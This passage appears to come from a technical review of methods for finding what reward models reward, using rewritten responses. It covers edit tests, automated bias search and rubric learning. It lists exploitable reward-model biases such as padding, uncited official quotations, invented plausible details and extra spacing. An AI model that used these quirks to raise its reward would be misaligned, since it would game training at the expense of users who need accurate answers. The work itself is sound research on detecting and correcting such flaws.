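The edits confirm informativeness and clarity as objectives and rule out enthusiasm. The result for the blend, "informative and well explained", is ambiguous because it depends on how the rewriter edits the response. With the most natural edit, the blend passes the test with a larger effect than either true objective. No edit can change the blend alone, because making a response more "informative and well explained" means making it more informative, better explained, or both.

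If the parts are also candidates, a second edit shows whether the reward depends on the blend itself or only on its parts. The analyst asks the rewriter to strengthen the blend while keeping informativeness and clarity the same. The rewriter must either give up or add enthusiasm, and the reward doesn't change in either case. This test is harder with a label such as "reads as if an expert wrote it", because the analyst can't tell from the label what to hold fixed. One option is to have a judge grade every rewritten response on all the other candidates, then regress the changes in reward on the changes in grades. The regression can separate informativeness, clarity and the blend because the edits change them in different proportions, and the changes in the table fit weights of 1, 1 and 0 respectively.

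### Explanations that predict but fail the edit

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a prediction test and an edit test to the same explanations. Its explainer takes a prompt and two responses and lists qualities that may account for the reward model's preference, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

In the prediction test, a judge sees one explanation and both responses and picks the response that fits the explanation better. The explanation counts as correct if the judge picks the response with the higher reward. In the edit test, a language model adds the quality the explanation describes to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged, including mistakes. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it.

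The evaluation used three reward models, with 300 pairs of responses and three explanations per pair. The two baselines were GPT-4o and an older method that can only choose from a fixed list of qualities.

| Reward model | Source of explanations | Predicted the preference | Passed both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Fixed list | 74% | 21% |
| | GPT-4o | 75% | 36% |
| | Trained explainers | 89–92% | 44–48% |
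| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | Fixed list | 72% | 23% |
| | GPT-4o | 79% | 35% |
| | Trained explainers | 82–86% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Fixed list | 74% | 19% |
| | GPT-4o | 77% | 38% |
| | Trained explainers | 87–88% | 43–45% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence against judging explanations by how well they predict preferences. The fixed list and GPT-4o predicted FsfairX's preferences equally well, yet GPT-4o's explanations passed both edits far more often. To pass the prediction test, an explanation only has to name a quality that is more evident in the preferred response. The two responses usually differ in many ways, so most accurate descriptions of their differences will pass.

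The trained explainers are three smaller language models. Each first learned to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, after which 25–40% of their own explanations passed both edits. He and colleagues then trained them to prefer explanations that had passed to ones that had failed. Training seems to have made the explainers much better at naming a real difference between two responses, but only slightly better at picking one that mattered to the reward model. Assuming that every explanation that passed both edits also predicted correctly, 44–50% of GPT-4o's correct predictions passed, compared with 46–53% of the trained explainers'.

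The pass rates don't estimate how many explanations are true. Only the direction of each change counts, so an edit that moved the score at random would pass one test half the time and both a quarter of the time. On the other hand, the percentages imply that nearly all 900 explanations are in the denominator, so those that the rewriter couldn't act on probably count as failures. He and colleagues also made random edits but report only their quality, not the share that passed, which would be a useful baseline.

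Several overlapping explanations can pass the test for the same pair of responses. For a question about mixing red and blue, the explainer named concise wording without filler, a cleaner format, and no padding or examples. All three passed, although the first and last are nearly the same. The three additions raised the reward by a total of 1.86 points, while the original responses were only 1.14 points apart. An analyst who treated each change as a separate weight would count some of the reward twice.

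The names can also be tested by using them to repair a reward model. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues collected explanations that passed both edits in cases where the reward model disagreed with people. They grouped these into six faults, including padding, needlessly formal wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. They added the faults to responses that people had rejected and retrained the model to keep preferring the better response. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data reached 76.2%, so most of that gain didn't depend on finding the faults. The named faults mattered more on a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% using ordinary data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used similar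 rewritten pairs against five known biases and reduced all of them, with the largest corrections for jargon and vagueness.

### Searching for biases with rewritten responses

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) use edits to search for faults as well as to check them. They define a bias as a quality that raises the reward on average but makes a response worse according to a strong LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They run the search separately on each of 20 topics.

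1. A language model reads several responses to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes qualities that might explain the order.
2. A rewriter adds each quality to a sample of responses with as few changes as possible. The reward model and the judge compare the versions with and without it.
3. The search keeps the qualities that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge.
4. A language model proposes four variations on each survivor, and the search returns to step 2.

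After five rounds, the surviving candidates are tested on new prompts with three rewriters from different companies. When greedy fitting works from a residual, an early mistake changes how later candidates score. Here it can't, because each candidate's score is its own measured effect, but it can still affect which variations the search tries. The output is also narrower than Obj-Disco's, since it is a set of separate faults that aren't meant to add up to the whole reward.

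To find out what the first step misses, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted known biases in the reward. They used three features that a simple text search can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They added a fixed bonus to the reward of any response with the feature, plus random noise, and checked whether the language model proposed the feature. The model often proposed it even when the bonus was small compared with the noise, and did best when some of the sampled responses had the feature and others lacked it.

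Each success rate comes from only ten trials, so even ten successes would be consistent with a true rate of 72%. All three features are well-known habits of chatbots, and success with a very weak signal suggests that the proposer was partly guessing. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy themselves infer that it also proposes features that don't separate high-scoring from low-scoring responses. The same doubt applies to Obj-Disco's tests, because the hidden objectives resembled the examples in the prompt.

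The main search examined Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking of reward models at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases from seven of the topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows four of the ten, and one candidate that failed this test.

| Added quality | Change in reward with each rewriter | Judge preferred the edited version |
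|---|---|---|
| Suggests a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 17–26% |
| Quotes a named official or agency without a citation | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 8–18% |
| Puts three spaces between words | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2% |
| Encourages a conspiracy theorist to document observations | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 11–55% |
| Uses long paragraphs for TikTok ideas (not significant for the reward model) | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 18–33% |

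Regression could not have found the effect of triple spaces, because none of the sampled responses had them. The search found it by accident. A typo in one sampled response led to the candidate "minor spelling or typographical errors", then to repeated words, then to extra spacing. The first two lowered the reward and the third raised it.

The effect of the spaces also depends on the topic. It ranges from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, and averages +0.07 over all 20 topics. A single weight for all prompts would make the spaces look harmless. The effect of lists varies too. It is 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts and 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

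An edit can confirm that a quality affects the reward without showing that the quality has been described correctly. After the search found the uncited quotations, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested a broader description of their own: false but plausible details about an invented event. Such details raised the reward by 2.52, about twice as much as the quotations did. They conclude that a discovered description may be a special case of a more general bias, or only a close correlate of it. Reading the rewritten pairs helps, but someone still has to think of the better description before it can be tested.

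### Searching for a whole rubric at once

OpenAI's ARGO (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*) also avoids greedy ordering, but does so by training a language model to write complete rubrics, each with several criteria and a scoring method. An LLM judge applies each rubric to pairs of responses, and the rubric gets a higher reward the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics that get high rewards, and notes on earlier attempts go into the next prompt.

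Criteria don't have to be selected individually, so two offsetting objectives could be added at the same time, and a poor early idea can be removed later. For one group of users, the early rubrics relied on elaborate rules that capped a response's score. Later rubrics omitted most of those rules and agreed better with the reward model.

For a group resembling ordinary ChatGPT users, the rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of held-out pairs. Rubrics trained directly on the users' own choices reached about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. One of the best rubrics, which has eight criteria, rewards concrete deliverables "even if minor inaccuracies" are present and lists a confident tone among the reward model's likely preferences.

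If confident responses usually contain concrete deliverables, a rubric can use one criterion in place of the other and lose little agreement with the reward model. Agreement therefore can't establish that the model rewards either one. Two rubrics that each match the reward model on 76% of pairs can disagree with each other on as many as 48%, if they make their mistakes on different pairs. The joint search removes errors caused by the order of selection, but not those caused by correlated criteria.

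Sodhi and colleagues don't report an edit test, but one could be run on one of their examples. A reward model for web pages gave a higher score to a page with a stronger layout even though its buttons were broken, so the rubric ranks layout above function. Repairing the buttons without changing the layout would show how much working buttons add to the reward. Sodhi and colleagues do propose removing a criterion from a rubric, training a language model on the result, and measuring how its behaviour changes. That would test the criterion's effect on training, but not its effect on the original reward.

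### What else the rewriter changes

All of these tests assume that the rewriter changes only one thing. In one of the sample edits from He and colleagues, the rewriter had to add a reference to the source before the answer "FM system" and produced "According to the statement, FM systems." The reward rose by 1.2 points, but the edit had also corrected the noun to a plural and added a full stop. LLM judges gave the edits in this study average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only what they should. But a reward model that responds to extra spaces may also respond to changes that a judge considers trivial.

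Rewriters also make changes they weren't asked to make. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, so they rewrite each response twice. To measure the effect of a quality that a response already has, they ask the rewriter to remove it and then to put it back, and they compare the two rewritten versions. Both versions have the rewriter's spelling and polish, so the effects of these cancel out.

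They tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not affect the score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also removed the typos and raised the score to −5.6, so comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly imply that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, adding more typos pushed the naive and single-rewrite estimates further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

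On real reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the naive comparison did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the models' apparent preference for long responses may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

The proof that double rewriting works requires the rewriter to make the same unintended changes in both directions. Correcting typos meets this condition, but changing length along with detail does not, because a rewriter adds words when it adds detail and cuts them when it removes detail. The two rewritten versions then differ in length as well as detail, so the estimated effect of detail includes the effect of length. Double rewriting therefore doesn't remove the effects of qualities closely correlated with the one being tested, which cause most of the trouble in greedy selection. Instructing the rewriter to keep the length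 constant helps, as does checking the length afterwards.

Using several rewriters gives some protection against one model's habits. In the last row of the table of Skywork biases, the effect was 6.37 with one rewriter and less than 1 with each of the other two. A study using only the first rewriter would have reported this as its largest bias. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy require an effect with at least two of the three rewriters. But all three can share a habit, such as adding words whenever they add detail.

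Some qualities are also hard to edit. A rewriter can add a disclaimer in one sentence, but correcting a faulty proof may mean replacing most of it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy steer their search away from qualities that need major changes, so it will tend to find problems with wording and format sooner than problems with reasoning.

### Qualities that work together

Editing one quality at a time can miss an objective that rewards a combination of qualities. Suppose a reward model gives one point to a response that contains both a recommendation and reasons for it, and nothing for either alone. Adding only one of them to a response that has neither leaves the score unchanged. Both qualities would fail the test used by He and colleagues, although removing either from a response that has both lowers the score by one point.

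The opposite pattern seems to occur in one of their published examples, a question about how many legs a MacBook has. The better response explained that it has none, and the worse one said four. Their scores differed by 6.7 points. Clarifying the context raised the worse response's score by 5.6 points, and describing the laptop's structure raised it by 5.7. Removing those qualities from the better response lowered its score by only 0.3 and 0.7 points. Perhaps either addition was enough to convey that a laptop has no legs, and the better response still conveyed this without one of them.

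To detect such patterns, an analyst needs four versions of each response: with neither quality, with each alone, and with both. Writing the scores as $R_{00}$, $R_{10}$, $R_{01}$ and $R_{11}$, the interaction is

$$R_{11}-R_{10}-R_{01}+R_{00}.$$

The interaction is zero if the qualities contribute separately, 1 in the recommendation example, and negative if either quality can substitute for the other. If it is nonzero, no weighted sum of the two objectives can describe the reward exactly. Ten candidate objectives have 45 pairs, which is a manageable number to test, but 1,024 possible combinations.

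### An edit test inside the greedy loop

An edit test would fit naturally in Obj-Disco's verification step, which follows each selection, but Chen and colleagues don't describe one there. Combining edit tests with greedy residual fitting appears to be untried. The search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy comes closest, but it doesn't fit a residual or build a weighted list.

A simple version of the test would rewrite responses to add the selected candidate and compare the change in reward with that from a placebo rewrite, which rephrases the response without changing any named quality. If adding the candidate doesn't raise the reward by more than the placebo does, the loop would reject it and move to the runner-up instead of discarding the whole batch. In the thoroughness-and-caution example, the test would reject organisation. It would not reject the blend of informativeness and clarity, because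 the reward rises whenever the rewriter improves the blend's parts.

To reject the blend, the rewriter has to hold other qualities fixed. Holding fixed only the objectives already on the list is not enough. The list is empty in the first round, so the blend passes. After informativeness is added, the rewriter can still strengthen the blend by improving clarity, so it passes again. It fails only once clarity is also on the list, and by then refitting would have reduced the blend's weight to zero. If the rewriter instead holds fixed every related candidate the proposer has named, selected or not, the blend can fail in the first round, provided the proposer has named both informativeness and clarity.

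Testing only the candidates that the regression ranks highest would also miss objectives that offset each other, so it is safer to test every candidate by rewriting responses. Three rounds of Obj-Disco yield at most 54 candidates. Testing all 54 on 240 responses, with two rewrites of each response per candidate, would take about 26,000 rewrites. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 for 50,000 rewrites of film reviews, so the rewriting might cost about $30 for texts of that length.

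The loop could then select objectives by the results of these edits instead of by correlation. It would rank candidates by the change in reward after an edit, minus the change that the current list predicts from the judge's grades of the two versions. After each addition, it would retest earlier selections with the new objective held fixed and delete any that no longer had an effect. The first experiment should use a reward built from known objectives, with a blend and an offsetting pair among the candidates, so that researchers can count how often the test corrects the list and how often it removes a true objective by mistake.
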